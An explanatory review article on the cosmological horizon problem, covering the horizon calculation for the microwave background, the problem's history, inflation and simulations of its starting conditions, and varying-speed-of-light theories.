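# The cosmological horizon problem: inflation, faster light and anthropic selection

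## Why distant parts of the sky should not match

The horizon problem is the puzzle of why the early universe was so uniform. The cosmic microwave background (CMB), the oldest light that telescopes can detect, has nearly the same temperature in every direction. But in the standard Big Bang model, most of the regions that emitted it were too far apart for even light to have travelled between them by then. The favoured explanation is cosmic inflation, a brief burst of accelerating expansion before the hot early phase. Other physicists and philosophers have proposed that light once travelled faster, that observers could only exist in a universe of roughly this kind, or that the universe simply began in a special state.

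### The expanding universe and its oldest light

Distant galaxies are moving apart, and the farther apart two of them are, the faster the distance between them grows. Cosmologists describe this expansion with a single function of time, the scale factor a(t), which equals 1 today. When a was 1/2, the distances between far-off galaxies were half what they are now. Dividing the distance between two points at time t by a(t) gives their comoving distance, which stays constant if the points move only with the expansion.

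Radiation was hotter when the universe was smaller, because its temperature varies as 1/a. Early on, ordinary matter was a plasma of loose nuclei and electrons, and light could not travel far before an electron scattered it. About 380,000 years after the Big Bang, the plasma had cooled to roughly 3,000 K, the electrons joined the nuclei to form neutral atoms, and the universe became transparent. This moment is called last scattering, and the light released then is the CMB. Distances have since grown by a factor of about 1,090, and the light has cooled by the same factor, to 2.73 K. Tkachev recounts in *Cosmology and Dark Matter* (2018) that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered the CMB by accident at Bell Labs in 1965, when their antenna picked up an excess signal that was the same in all directions. Later instruments found variations of only about one part in 100,000, or some 30 millionths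 of a degree.

*In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?* (Carroll, 2014) points out that atomic physics largely fixes the temperature at which the plasma turns transparent, so every region would have released its light at about 3,000 K whatever its earlier history. The uniformity observed today therefore shows that light from every direction has cooled by the same factor since its release. This is usually taken to mean that regions on opposite sides of the sky expanded and cooled at the same rate and reached 3,000 K at the same time. Carroll adds that this is an inference, because a lumpy early universe could in principle produce the same uniform sky if differences in the later expansion happened to cancel the effect of the lumps in every direction. Cosmologists assume that this did not happen.

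### How far light could travel before last scattering

The particle horizon at a given time is the greatest distance light can have travelled since the Big Bang. In a short interval dt light covers a distance c dt, and dividing by the scale factor at that moment converts this into comoving distance. Adding up the intervals gives the comoving horizon:

χ(t) = ∫ c dt / a(t), from the Big Bang to time t.

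To work this out one needs the history of a(t), which general relativity ties to the density of the universe. If space is flat, the square of the expansion rate H = (da/dt)/a is proportional to the density. The density of matter falls as 1/a³, simply because the volume grows. The density of radiation falls as 1/a⁴, because each photon also loses energy as the universe expands. The two were equal when a had the value a_eq, about 1/3400. With both included, H² is proportional to (a + a_eq)/a⁴. Replacing dt by da/(aH) then turns the integral into one over da/√(a + a_eq), and the result is

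χ(a) = K [√(a + a_eq) − √a_eq],

where K depends only on today's expansion rate and matter density. *Wandering in the Background*, a thesis on the CMB, gives the same formula in a slightly different form. While radiation outweighed matter the horizon grew in proportion to a, and later it grew as √a.

At last scattering a = 1/1090, and the bracket is 0.0348 − 0.0171 = 0.0177. Today a = 1, and the bracket is 0.983. The CMB has been travelling between those two times, so the comoving distance to its source is 0.983 − 0.018 = 0.965 in the same units. Dividing the horizon by this distance cancels K, so the horizon at last scattering spans an angle of 0.0177/0.965 = 0.018 radians, or about 1 degree. *Lecture Notes in Cosmology* (2018) gives the same 0.018, and *Cosmic Inflation* (2024) also puts the limit of causal contact at about 1 degree.

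The formula leaves out dark energy, which speeds up the recent expansion. Including it shortens the distance to the CMB by about a tenth and raises the angle to 1.2 degrees. With the expansion rate and densities that Tkachev lists, the comoving horizon at last scattering is about 900 million light-years, compared with a distance of 45 billion light-years to the CMB. The horizon's actual size at the time was 1,090 times smaller, about 840,000 light-years. That is farther than light would travel in 380,000 years through static space, because the expansion kept stretching the distance the light had already covered.

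Everything that could have affected a point of the CMB sky by last scattering lies within a ball of this radius centred on that point. When two points are a little more than 2 degrees apart, about four widths of the full moon, their balls no longer overlap, so the points share no causal past. Points between 1 and 2 degrees apart could not have influenced each other, but a place midway between them could have influenced both. This is why some accounts give the limit as 1 degree and others as 2. Points on opposite sides of the sky lie about 100 horizon distances apart.

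A circle with a radius of θ radians covers a fraction θ²/4 of the sky, so about 4/θ² such patches fit on it. That is 12,000 patches for θ = 0.018, or 10,000 once dark energy is included. *Beyond the Standard Model Cocktail* (2022) uses this method and gets 10,000. *Quantum Effects in Cosmology* (2020) also starts from 0.018 but gets 40,000, because it takes the area of a patch as θ² instead of πθ². The 2022 work also notes that pressure waves in the plasma travelled at only about 1/√3 of the speed of light, so the regions that pressure could have evened out were even smaller.

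It may seem that the problem should disappear at earlier times, when everything was closer together. It gets worse. When the scale factor was a thousandth of its value at last scattering, the comoving horizon was about 660 times smaller, and each horizon contained correspondingly less of the matter now in view. (Alan Guth, who proposed inflation, made his own count of disconnected regions at a far earlier moment, and it is vastly larger.)

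Light could travel only a limited comoving distance before last scattering because the expansion was slowing down. The past can be divided into e-folds, periods in which the universe grew by a factor of 2.72. During each one, light crosses a comoving distance of roughly c divided by da/dt, the speed at which the scale factor is growing. Gravity from matter and radiation reduces that speed over time, so it was higher in the past and light covered less comoving distance per e-fold. In the radiation era, each e-fold added 2.72 times less distance than the one after it. There are infinitely many e-folds between the Big Bang and last scattering, but their contributions shrink fast enough going back in time that the sum is finite and rather small. If the expansion had been speeding up, the early e-folds would have contributed most, and the horizon could have been arbitrarily large. A larger c at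 early times would have a similar effect.

The particle horizon differs from the Hubble radius, which is the speed of light divided by the current expansion rate, though many discussions confuse the two. The particle horizon depends on the whole history of expansion, not just the rate at one moment. In a universe with only radiation the two distances are equal, and with only matter the particle horizon is twice the Hubble radius, so the confusion matters little in the standard model. Harrison (1991), in *Hubble Spheres and Particle Horizons*, insists on the distinction because inflation makes the particle horizon far larger than the Hubble radius.

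### How the problem came to matter

Before the CMB was discovered, Rindler (1956), in *Visual Horizons in World Models*, defined the particle horizon and worked out its properties in expanding universes. Some accounts date the horizon problem from that paper, but Brawer (1996), in *Inflationary Cosmology and the Horizon and Flatness Problems*, a physics thesis on the problem's history, found no statement of the problem itself before Charles Misner's work in the late 1960s.

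By then observers knew that the CMB was uniform to within 0.2 per cent. Misner called this the most accurate fact in cosmology and thought it deserved a better explanation than a universe that had been symmetric from the start. He hoped to show that many different irregular beginnings would all have become smooth, through friction from neutrinos for example. His *Mixmaster Universe* (1969) addressed the horizons directly by describing a closed universe that expands unevenly, so that light can travel all the way around it in one direction, then in another, and so on without end. Other researchers later showed that the model did not work.

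After that the problem had no solution, and Brawer found that few cosmologists gave it much thought, although two leading textbooks of the early 1970s described it. She and the physicist Alan Lightman interviewed 27 prominent researchers between 1987 and 1990. Most had known of the problem before inflation but had treated it as a matter of initial conditions, which nobody could do anything about. Martin Rees recalled feeling that the answer would have to wait for a quantum theory of gravity. Guth was working on magnetic monopoles when he arrived at inflation, and heard of the horizon problem only some weeks afterwards. Once there was a solution, cosmologists put the problem at the front of their talks and papers, and David Schramm told the interviewers that people don't always show their weaknesses but can always show their successes.

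Brawer acknowledges that these are memories, collected years after inflation had changed how cosmologists saw the horizon problem. They do agree with the published record, where the problem seldom appears before 1981. She concludes that the problem and inflation made each other respectable. This finding is about cosmologists, and a problem they neglected can still be real. But many able people knew the facts and were not troubled by them, which is a reason to examine carefully what the problem is.

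### What needs explaining

Carroll separates two versions of the problem. In the causal version, no influence could have coordinated regions whose pasts do not overlap, so there is no reason for them to look alike. This follows from the calculation above, and it rules out any smoothing process that works within the standard expansion and the usual speed of light. But Carroll finds it weak as a statement of a problem. Having no reason to expect equal temperatures does not give us a reason to expect unequal ones. We would need some idea of what the universe should have looked like before the match could count as a problem.

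The equilibration version is meant to fill this gap. Hot and cold gas in a box will mix until the temperature is the same throughout. Regions with a shared past could have reached a common temperature in the same way, but regions 100 horizon distances apart had no time to, so their equal temperatures are surprising.

The mathematical physicist Sheldon Goldstein has an objection to this, which Carroll reports from unpublished work. Suppose two boxes of gas have never been in contact, and one knows only their total number of particles and total energy. Goldstein says one should expect their temperatures to be equal, even if the boxes have never exchanged anything, because far more of the possible microscopic arrangements have equal temperatures than unequal ones. For an ideal gas, if the boxes hold N₁ and N₂ particles with energies E₁ and E₂, the number of arrangements is proportional to E₁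 to the power 3N₁/2 times E₂ to the power 3N₂/2. With the total energy fixed, this product has a very sharp peak where E₁/N₁ = E₂/N₂, which is where the temperatures are equal. With 10²² particles in each box, the temperatures in a typical arrangement differ by about one part in 10¹¹.

If the early universe was like this, the horizon problem largely disappears. In the equilibration version of the problem, an even temperature is the natural condition of a gas, and Goldstein argues that a natural condition needs no history of contact to produce it. The argument depends on the assumption that all arrangements with the given total energy are equally likely. There is a physical reason to assume this for an ordinary gas that has sat in a box for a long time, since nearly every starting state evolves towards equilibrium, but there is no such reason for the beginning of the universe. Carroll is still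 willing to count states to find out which features of the universe might be clues to unknown physics, and for that purpose he accepts the conclusion about the boxes.

He denies that it carries over to the universe, because gravity in the boxes is negligible. A body of gas larger than the Jeans length breaks up into clumps because its own gravity overcomes its pressure. The Jeans length is the speed of sound divided by √(Gρ), where G is Newton's constant and ρ is the density. For cold matter the speed of sound is practically zero, so clumps can grow at every scale. Counting the possible arrangements also shows that matter should clump. When some particles fall close together, they release energy that can fling others far away or to great speeds. Newton's law sets no limit on this process, so lumpy arrangements outnumber smooth ones without bound. In general relativity, the most probable state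 for enough energy in a given volume is usually a black hole.

So a state of the universe picked at random would be very uneven, both within a single horizon and between horizons, and Goldstein's reassurance fails. The equilibration version also fails, because more time to interact would have made the even CMB harder to explain. Carroll imagines a universe that does not expand and has existed forever, so that every region has had unlimited time to interact with every other. Gravity would have pulled its contents into clumps long ago.

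One might reply that the plasma was in equilibrium in every respect except gravity. Tkachev says that the early universe was in thermal equilibrium because a denser medium reaches equilibrium faster. Carroll doubts that gravity can be set aside, since it acts on the same particles. The two statements are compatible if Tkachev's is about collisions. Rapid collisions bring the particles in any small region to a common temperature, but they don't synchronize the cooling of distant regions.

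Carroll's argument concerns which states are most numerous and where matter ends up given enough time, but the real universe had only 380,000 years before last scattering. Expansion also works against clumping, and he notes that density irregularities shrink in a universe of pure radiation. He does not claim to know what the CMB would look like if its distant regions had been in contact, so he calls the horizon problem inconclusive. He has shown, however, that contact alone would not explain why those regions match. Either something also smoothed them faster than gravity could make them lumpy, or they were smooth from the beginning, which is true of only a minute fraction of the histories that general relativity allows.

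## Cosmic inflation and the start it needs

Inflation is the leading candidate for a process that smoothed the early universe before gravity could make it lumpy. Guth (1980), in *The Inflationary Universe*, calculated how much extra expansion would solve the horizon problem.

### Guth's numbers

Guth began his calculation at a temperature of 10¹⁷ GeV, or about 10³⁰ K. (A GeV, or billion electronvolts, is a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for temperature.) At about a hundred times that temperature, quantum gravity becomes important, and nobody knows its equations. When the universe was at 10¹⁷ GeV, the region that has since grown into the observable universe had a radius about 5 × 10²⁷ times the distance light could have travelled. Cubing this ratio gives about 10⁸³ separate volumes that had never been in contact. There are far more of these than the 10,000 patches of the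 CMB sky because they are volumes rather than areas, and the time is much earlier. Even at 10⁻³ GeV, Guth found 10²² such volumes.

If the universe expanded by an extra factor Z along the way, the region that became the observable universe was Z times smaller at the start than the standard model implies. It fits inside a single horizon if Z is more than 5 × 10²⁷, which is about 64 e-folds.

Guth admitted that the calculation follows light back to time zero, through a period in which he did not trust the equations, so quantum gravity might remove the horizon problem on its own. He preferred a mechanism that worked at lower temperatures, where the physics was easier to study.

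### An energy that expansion does not dilute

Guth took his mechanism from grand unified theories, which treat three of the fundamental forces as one at very high energies. In these theories, the universe goes through a phase transition as it cools, much as water does when it freezes. If the transition is slow to start, the universe supercools and gets stuck in a "false vacuum", a state with a large energy density that does not come from particles. Expansion thins out matter and radiation but leaves this energy density unchanged.

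Such energy must have negative pressure. When a volume of false vacuum grows by dV, its energy rises by ρ dV, because the density ρ stays the same. An ordinary gas with pressure p loses energy p dV when it expands. For the false vacuum's energy to rise by ρ dV, its pressure has to be p = −ρ, in units where the speed of light is 1.

In general relativity pressure is a source of gravity too, and the scale factor obeys

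(d²a/dt²)/a = −(4πG/3)(ρ + 3p).

For matter and radiation the last bracket is positive, so the expansion slows down. With p = −ρ the bracket equals −2ρ, and the expansion speeds up. The density then stays constant, so the expansion rate H, given by H² = 8πGρ/3, is also constant, and a(t) grows as e^(Ht).

Because the expansion is speeding up, the earliest e-folds add the most to the comoving horizon, and each extra e-fold at the start makes the horizon about 2.72 times larger.

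How many e-folds the observable universe needs depends on the energy scale E at which inflation happened. Qiu and Huang (2026), in *Inflation in a nutshell*, estimate the minimum as

N = ln[(T₀/H₀)(E/M)],

where T₀ and H₀ are today's CMB temperature and expansion rate, M is the reduced Planck mass of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ GeV, and all four quantities are in energy units. T₀/H₀ is about 10²⁹. Raising E tenfold makes the observable region ten times smaller at the end of inflation, because the universe then has to expand ten times more to cool to 2.73 K. It also makes the Hubble radius during inflation a hundred times smaller, because H varies as E²/M. Inflation must therefore supply another factor of ten, which is 2.3 e-folds. The formula gives 45 e-folds for 10⁹ GeV, 59 for 10¹⁵ GeV and 64 for Guth's 10¹⁷ GeV.

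### How inflation ends

By Guth's account, his version of inflation had no acceptable ending. A false vacuum decays when bubbles of ordinary vacuum appear in it at random and grow at close to the speed of light. Space expands enough only if bubbles are rare, with fewer than about one forming per hundred Hubble volumes in each Hubble time (1/H). But then the space between the bubbles expands too fast for them ever to fill it. The energy that a bubble releases goes into its wall and turns into heat only after many collisions with other walls. The oldest bubbles would be up to 10²⁸ times larger than the youngest, and only collisions with bubbles of similar size could turn the energy in their walls into heat. Guth found that each cluster of bubbles would contain only a few of the largest size, so these collisions would not happen and the result would be grossly uneven. Sloth (2026), in *Three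 Advanced Lectures on Inflation*, adds that the observable universe cannot lie inside a single bubble either, because space there would be far too curved.

Guth published in the hope that somebody else would find a way out. Andrei Linde did so in 1982, as did Andreas Albrecht and Paul Steinhardt. In their version, slow-roll inflation, the energy belongs to a field φ, the inflaton, whose value changes gradually. It has density ½(dφ/dt)² + V(φ) and pressure ½(dφ/dt)² − V(φ), where V is its potential energy. If V is nearly flat the field moves slowly, the first term is negligible, and the pressure is close to −ρ. The equation of motion is

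d²φ/dt² + 3H dφ/dt + dV/dφ = 0.

The middle term acts as friction and makes any excess speed die away as 1/a³, so different starting speeds lead to the same slow roll. Inflation stops when the field reaches a steeper part of the potential. The field then oscillates and decays into the hot particles of the standard Big Bang.

A false vacuum is the same at every moment, so nothing in it determines when it ends. The inflaton changes over time, and its value at each place determines how much inflation is left there. Sloth compares this to a clock. The observable universe grew from a tiny region in which the inflaton had almost the same value throughout, so inflation ended at almost the same time everywhere in it. Places now on opposite sides of the sky therefore entered the hot phase with matching densities, without any signal having to pass between them when inflation ended.

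### Smoothing without mixing

Inflation smooths the universe by stretching it. It does not rely on regions with a shared past exchanging heat until they reach the same temperature, though they could have done so. Once the expansion has carried two places more than a Hubble radius apart, they cannot exchange signals for as long as inflation lasts. Any lump is stretched until it is much wider than the region an observer can see, and its energy thins out. The energy density of long-wave gradients in the inflaton falls as 1/a², more slowly than that of matter or radiation, but after 60 e-folds it has still dropped by a factor of 10⁵², while the potential energy has hardly changed. Inflation can therefore outpace gravitational clumping, which Carroll showed contact alone could not do. The universe as a whole may still be very uneven on scales too large to observe.

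Robert Wald proved in 1983 that stretching wins under fairly broad conditions. He considered universes that are the same at every place but may expand at different rates in different directions. They also contain a positive cosmological constant Λ, an energy of empty space that acts like a permanent false vacuum. The average expansion rate then satisfies

H² = Λ/3 + (terms for matter, uneven expansion and curvature).

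Unless space is closed, none of the terms in the bracket can be negative. Einstein's equations also require dH/dt to be at most Λ/3 − H², so H falls towards √(Λ/3) within a few e-folds. Λ alone then accounts for H², so every term in the bracket must have become negligible. Physicists call this a no-hair theorem because the universe loses its distinguishing features.

Wald's theorem doesn't cover lumpy universes, the case that matters most here. It assumes that every place is alike from the beginning and that the universe is already expanding. Even then, a closed universe can collapse before Λ takes over. Λ also lasts forever, whereas an inflaton can roll off the flat part of its potential. The theorem therefore shows that inflation removes differences between directions once it is under way, but not that it can begin in a lumpy universe.

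### Evidence beyond uniformity

Inflation also explains the small variations in the CMB. Some of the patterns are much wider than 2 degrees, so in the standard model they connect places with no shared past. According to inflation, they began as quantum fluctuations of the inflaton. Each fluctuation stretched until it was wider than the Hubble radius and then stopped oscillating. After inflation the Hubble radius outgrew the fluctuation, which then set off a pressure wave in the plasma. Waves of the same length all started together, so they were still in step at last scattering. Some lengths were then at full compression and others in mid-swing, which is why the strength of the variations rises and falls with angular size. *Cosmic Inflation* lists these coherent oscillations among the theory's predictions. Cosmic strings, once a rival explanation for the origin of galaxies, cannot be the main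 source of the variations, because they would have kept stirring the plasma inside the horizon and put the waves out of step.

The strength of the variations at a given scale depends on H and on how quickly H was falling when that scale outgrew the Hubble radius. Both changed slowly, so the strength should be nearly the same at every scale. If the strength were exactly the same, the spectral tilt n_s would be 1, and the simplest models put it slightly lower. *Cosmic Inflation* quotes 0.9645 ± 0.0049 from the Planck satellite, seven standard deviations below 1, and notes that theorists had predicted the difference before it was measured. Adding data from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope raises the value. Qiu and Huang report that the higher value disfavours Starobinsky inflation, one of the standard models, at more than 95 per cent confidence. The newer measurements also test a theory with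 a varying speed of light.

Inflation should also have produced gravitational waves, which would leave a faint swirling pattern in the polarisation of the CMB. Their strength depends only on H, so finding them would reveal the energy scale of inflation. Cosmologists express this strength as r, its ratio to the strength of the density variations. Qiu and Huang report that the waves have not been detected, and cite the BICEP/Keck collaboration's 2021 limit of r below 0.036 at 95 per cent confidence. With the measured strength of the density variations, about 2 × 10⁻⁹, this puts the energy scale below about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ GeV, so by the formula above the observable universe needs no more than about 62 e-folds. The lack of a detection is consistent with inflation, because r can be arbitrarily small. In simple models, r above about 0.002 means that φ moved by more than a Planck mass (large-field inflation),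 and a much smaller r usually means that it moved a shorter distance (small-field inflation).

Other theories could also explain much of this evidence. For fluctuations to outgrow the Hubble radius, the size of da/dt has to increase with time. Sloth notes that this happens in both accelerated expansion and accelerated contraction. The pre-Big Bang and ekpyrotic models, in which the universe shrinks before it expands, are based on accelerated contraction. A falling speed of light also lets fluctuations outgrow the Hubble radius, because that radius is c/H. Theorists have found versions of these alternatives with a tilt near 1. Sloth sets contraction aside because the switch to expansion would violate an energy condition that well-behaved theories are thought to obey, but this argument is theoretical, not observational. Gravitational waves would be better evidence for telling inflation from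 ekpyrotic models, which produce almost none at the wavelengths that the CMB can reveal.

### Does inflation need a smooth start?

Guth's equations assumed that the universe was uniform from the beginning. He wrote that if this assumption were necessary, it would be "senseless to talk about 'solving' the horizon problem". But he expected particle collisions and the damping of irregularities to smooth at least some regions over distances shorter than the horizon, so that inflation could start in one of them.

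Vachaspati and Trodden, in *Causality and Cosmic Inflation*, argue that a region of that size is too small. They consider a shell of light moving inwards towards the centre of the patch that is about to inflate. At a distance x from the centre, the rays spread apart or draw together at the rate

θ = (2/a)(H − 1/x).

Within the Hubble radius 1/H, θ is negative and rays aimed at the centre converge, as they would in ordinary space. Farther out, the expansion is so fast that even these rays spread apart. If energy density is never negative and pressure is never below −ρ, gravity can only focus light, so converging rays cannot begin to spread. But an inflating patch has to be larger than its own Hubble radius, and inward rays near its edge do spread. The rays that enter it must therefore have been spreading already, so the edge must lie beyond the Hubble radius of the universe outside. In a radiation-dominated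 universe, that Hubble radius equals the particle horizon. The patch would then have to be smooth over a distance that no earlier process could have made smooth, and inflation would have its own horizon problem.

In a later essay, *What is the homogeneity of our universe telling us?*, Trodden and Vachaspati (1999) conclude that inflation makes the problem less severe without solving it. They compare the universe to a table with a hundred coins, all heads up. Suggesting that someone came along and turned them over helps only if one knows how likely such a person was to appear. Bolejko and Stoeger (2010), in *Conditions for spontaneous homogenization of the Universe*, call the situation a vicious circle. They also looked for a way out in which the universe smooths itself before inflation. In the mostly spherical models they studied, this happens if the density is high enough compared with the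 curvature of space and with the gradients of pressure and viscosity. They left the question of whether the real universe met these conditions to numerical work.

Vachaspati and Trodden note that their argument does not apply if the universe was inflating from its first moment, if space has an unusual topology, if a singularity borders the patch, or if quantum effects or new fields alter Einstein's equations or the energy condition. It also does not apply to Linde's chaotic inflation, which starts at the Planck scale. The argument concerns the patch when inflation begins and does not explain how the patch became smooth.

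### Simulations of uneven beginnings

*Beginning inflation in an inhomogeneous universe* (East, Kleban and colleagues, 2015) uses this last gap. They solved Einstein's equations in three dimensions for an expanding universe in which the gradients of the inflaton held a thousand times more energy than its potential. They varied the length of the lumps in the field from about six Hubble radii to less than one, the number of overlapping waves, and the shape of the potential. When the lumps were short, the gradient energy fell as 1/a⁴, like radiation, until the potential energy dominated and inflation began. The longest lumps collapsed into black holes in about one Hubble time, but the space around them kept expanding and inflated.

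At that rate, a factor of 1,000 disappears by the time the universe has grown 5.6-fold. Meanwhile, the Hubble radius grows about fourfold in comoving distance, so the patch that inflates comes from roughly 4³ = 64 of the original Hubble volumes, none of which had to be smooth. East and colleagues accept that the patch must be large when inflation starts, but in their simulations ordinary expansion and collapse produce such a patch from a lumpy beginning.

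Inflation failed in some runs where the lumps took φ beyond the plateau, the flat part of the potential. From there, the field could slide to the minimum before the gradients faded. The simulations also assumed considerable order at the start, with space flat on average, the field at rest, and every place expanding at the same rate, including places that had never been in contact.

Clough, Lim and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Inflation to Inhomogeneous Initial Conditions*, relaxed the last assumption and compared different potentials. They acknowledge that a fast, uniform initial expansion favours inflation, so for large-field inflation they also tried starts in which some regions were contracting. These regions could form black holes, but inflation still occurred as long as space was expanding on average. Making the lumps stronger did not stop inflation either. Stronger lumps brought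 faster expansion, and the largest black hole the team could produce was only about a fifth of the inflationary Hubble radius.

Small-field inflation was much more fragile. In one model it failed when the gradients held only a ten-thousandth as much energy as the potential, and in a model with a steeper edge, less than a millionth was enough to stop it. Once one region dropped off the plateau, it pulled the rest off too. Marsh, Barrow and Ganguly (2018), in *Inhomogeneous Initial Data and Small-Field Inflation*, reply that one should follow the lumps from an earlier time. In many of the histories they considered, the lumps had faded enough for inflation by the time it was due to start. Joana and Clesse (2020), in *Inhomogeneous initial conditions for inflation*, simulated two plateau models, Starobinsky and Higgs inflation, starting from uneven field values or speeds, and inflation began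 in both.

Giannadakis, Elley and colleagues (2025), in *A critical value of the inflationary tensor-to-scalar ratio from inhomogeneous inflation*, looked for the point at which a plateau becomes too narrow. They gave gradient, kinetic and potential energy equal shares, chose a starting value of φ that would have produced 100 e-folds in a uniform universe, and varied the width of the potential's central dip. A run succeeded if at least one patch the size of a Hubble radius inflated for 60 e-folds. Runs failed when the width corresponded to r below about 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, thousands of times less than the present limit. In a few runs the lumps pushed the field farther up the plateau and made inflation last longer, in one case for 619 e-folds. The threshold depends on the field's starting value and disappears if that value is high enough. The *Snowmass White Paper* (2022) suggests that if gravitational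 waves stay undetected, the more fragile models may need something extra, such as an earlier period of inflation, to create suitable starting conditions.

Critics doubt that these starts are typical. David Garfinkle, Anna Ijjas and Steinhardt, who helped invent slow-roll inflation, suggested in 2023 that a different choice of initial curvature could change the outcome, though Giannadakis and colleagues note that this is disputed. Most of the simulations use a periodic box, in which anything that leaves one side re-enters on the other. In *Starting inflation in asymptotically flat spacetimes*, Brady, Baumgarte and Clough (2026) explain how this can bias the result. In the usual kind of box, the curvature term must average to zero, so expansion or contraction must balance the energy inside, and modellers choose expansion. Other researchers have found that regions with strong initial curvature,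 which they consider more representative, tend not to inflate.

Brady and colleagues used a space that becomes flat and empty far away instead of a box. They gave the inflaton a single spherical bump and varied the bump's width and how much of its potential energy went into curving space. Inflation succeeded only when the bump was several times wider than 1/√(Gρ), a length comparable to the Hubble radius during inflation. Dalia Goldwirth and Tsvi Piran had found much the same around 1990, using less general initial conditions.

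The value of φ outside the bump explains much of the difference from the earlier simulations. East and colleagues set the average value of φ on the plateau, and when its whole range also lay there, some region was bound to inflate once the gradients had faded. Brady and colleagues put only the bump on the plateau, and a narrow bump disperses or collapses. Inflation can therefore start without a smooth patch, but φ still needs a suitable value across many regions that have never been in contact. East and colleagues point out that if the plateau goes on forever, nearly every value is suitable, so no coordination between regions is needed. Giannadakis and colleagues see good reasons to doubt that a plateau could be endless. Simulations cannot determine how common a suitable start would be, because each one follows a single set of starting conditions chosen by the researchers.

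## A faster speed of light in the early universe

Inflation enlarges the comoving horizon, the integral of c dt/a, by changing how the scale factor a grows. Theories with a varying speed of light (VSL) change c instead. In *Superluminary Universe* (1993), John Moffat proposed that light was enormously faster just after the Big Bang and then dropped to its present speed. Albrecht and Magueijo developed a similar idea in *A time varying speed of light as a solution to cosmological puzzles* (1998), without knowing of Moffat's papers. Albrecht had helped invent slow-roll inflation, and neither he nor Magueijo opposed inflation, but they thought cosmology would benefit from a competing theory.

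### How much faster light must have been

Suppose the speed of light fell from c₁ to today's value c₀ at a time t_c, while the universe expanded just as in the standard model. Let η be the sum of dt/a from the Big Bang to a given time, so that light with a constant speed c covers a comoving distance cη. At t_c the horizon was c₁η_c. The part of the universe now in view was then a ball of comoving radius c₀(η₀ − η_c), where η₀ is the value of η today. The ball lies well inside the horizon if

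c₁/c₀ ≫ η₀/η_c.

The earlier the change, the smaller η_c is, and the larger the ratio of speeds has to be. For a change at the Planck temperature, about 10¹⁹ GeV, Albrecht and Magueijo give the condition

log₁₀(c₁/c₀) ≫ 32 − ½ log₁₀ z_eq,

where z_eq, about 3,400, is the redshift at which matter and radiation had equal densities. The right-hand side is 30.2, so light must have travelled more than 10³⁰ times faster than it does now. The standard formula for the comoving horizon leads to the same figure: the scale factor at the Planck temperature was about 2 × 10⁻³², and η has grown by a factor of 1.7 × 10³⁰ since then. If the change came later, at 10¹⁵ GeV, a ratio above about 10²⁶ would do. In a later paper, *Large Varying Light Velocity as a Solution to the Problems in Cosmology*, Moffat worked with a factor of about 5 × 10²⁹.

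### Smoothing by breaking conservation laws

Albrecht and Magueijo, like Carroll, point out that a large horizon does not guarantee a smooth universe. In their model, pressure at first stops gravity from pulling matter into lumps. The speed of sound in hot radiation is proportional to c, so when c was huge, so was the Jeans length, the scale below which pressure prevents collapse. The whole region now in view was then smaller than the Jeans length.

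The drop in c then erases most of the unevenness that is left. Albrecht and Magueijo keep the equations that tie the expansion to the density, and simply let c change in them. The mass density ρ then obeys

dρ/dt + 3H(ρ + p/c²) = (3Kc²/4πGa²) × (dc/dt)/c,

where K is 1 for closed space, 0 for flat space and −1 for open space. If c is constant, the right-hand side is zero and mass and energy are conserved as usual. If c falls, a closed universe, which is denser than a flat one expanding at the same rate, loses mass, and an open universe gains it. Either way the density moves towards the value for flat space. Much the same happens from place to place, with dense regions losing matter and sparse ones gaining it. In a sudden change the contrast between them shrinks in proportion to c, so a 10³⁰-fold drop makes the universe 10³⁰ times smoother.

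Smoothing the universe this way violates some basic principles of physics. Special relativity rests on Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics, including the speed of light, are the same for all observers in steady motion. A speed of light that depends only on time requires a preferred definition of time. Albrecht and Magueijo choose the time kept by observers who move with the cosmic expansion, and their equations hold only in that frame. Energy is not conserved while c changes, even in a flat universe, because the energy of a given mass is proportional to c². Freely falling bodies also do not follow the paths that general relativity predicts. None of this conflicts with experiment if c changed only in the very early universe, but the idea is then hard to test. Albrecht and Magueijo did not settle what made c change, and described their approach as a curiosity that might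 prompt a proper theory.

They also pointed out that the smoothing works too well. Even if the universe was at the Planck temperature just after the change, the remaining thermal fluctuations would be far too weak to grow into galaxies. A suitable choice of how c fell over time could leave stronger fluctuations, but they thought this would look "ludicrously contrived" without a mechanism for the change. They preferred to attribute the seeds of galaxies to a later process, such as the formation of cosmic strings. Observations of the CMB have since ruled out strings as the main source, so the original model can account for the uniformity of the sky but not for its small variations.

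### Whether a change in c means anything

Measuring a speed requires a rod and a clock, which could also change. Since 1983 the metre has been defined as the distance light travels in a fixed fraction of a second, so under that definition c cannot vary. Albrecht and Magueijo note that if the rod and clock are made of atoms, a measurement of c is really a measurement of the fine-structure constant, a pure number that expresses the strength of electromagnetism. If that number changed, one could attribute the change to c, to the charge of the electron or to Planck's constant. They let c and Planck's constant vary together and kept the charge fixed.

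Ellis and Uzan (2003), in *'c' is the speed of light, isn't it?*, add that c has several roles in physics. It is the speed of electromagnetic waves, the limiting speed that links space with time, and the speed of gravitational waves. It also appears in the factor 8πG/c⁴, which sets how strongly matter curves spacetime. These speeds are equal in standard physics but need not be in a new theory, so anyone proposing such a theory has to specify which of them varies. Ellis (2007), in *Note on Varying Speed of Light Cosmologies*, points out that changing c only in 8πG/c⁴ amounts to changing the strength of gravity. He also shows that a sudden jump of c in the formula for spacetime intervals can result from the choice of time coordinate alone, since multiplying the earlier time coordinate by c₁/c₀ removes the jump without changing anything physical.

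Avelino and Martins (1999), in *Does a varying speed of light solve the cosmological problems?*, constructed a theory that illustrates this objection. It lets c vary freely but keeps Lorentz invariance and covariance, the principle that the laws take the same form in any coordinates. In a flat, radiation-filled universe, their equations make da/dt proportional to c/a. If light was a million times faster at a given a, the universe was also expanding a million times faster. The comoving distance that light crosses in each e-fold, roughly c divided by da/dt, is therefore the same as it would be with a constant c, and the horizon problem remains. In this theory, only a pressure below −ρc²/3 solves the problem, which is the condition inflation uses. Albrecht and Magueijo get a different answer because the expansion in their model does not speed up along with the light.

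Avelino and Martins conclude that a theory that reduces to general relativity has to give up Lorentz invariance, covariance or the strong energy condition (that ρ + 3p/c² is never negative) to solve the horizon problem. They concede that their general argument is "not strictly a proof", because it assumes that there are always units in which such a theory becomes the standard one. In their view, the broken symmetries solve the problem and the varying c is a side effect, and a theory whose constants do not vary might also solve it.

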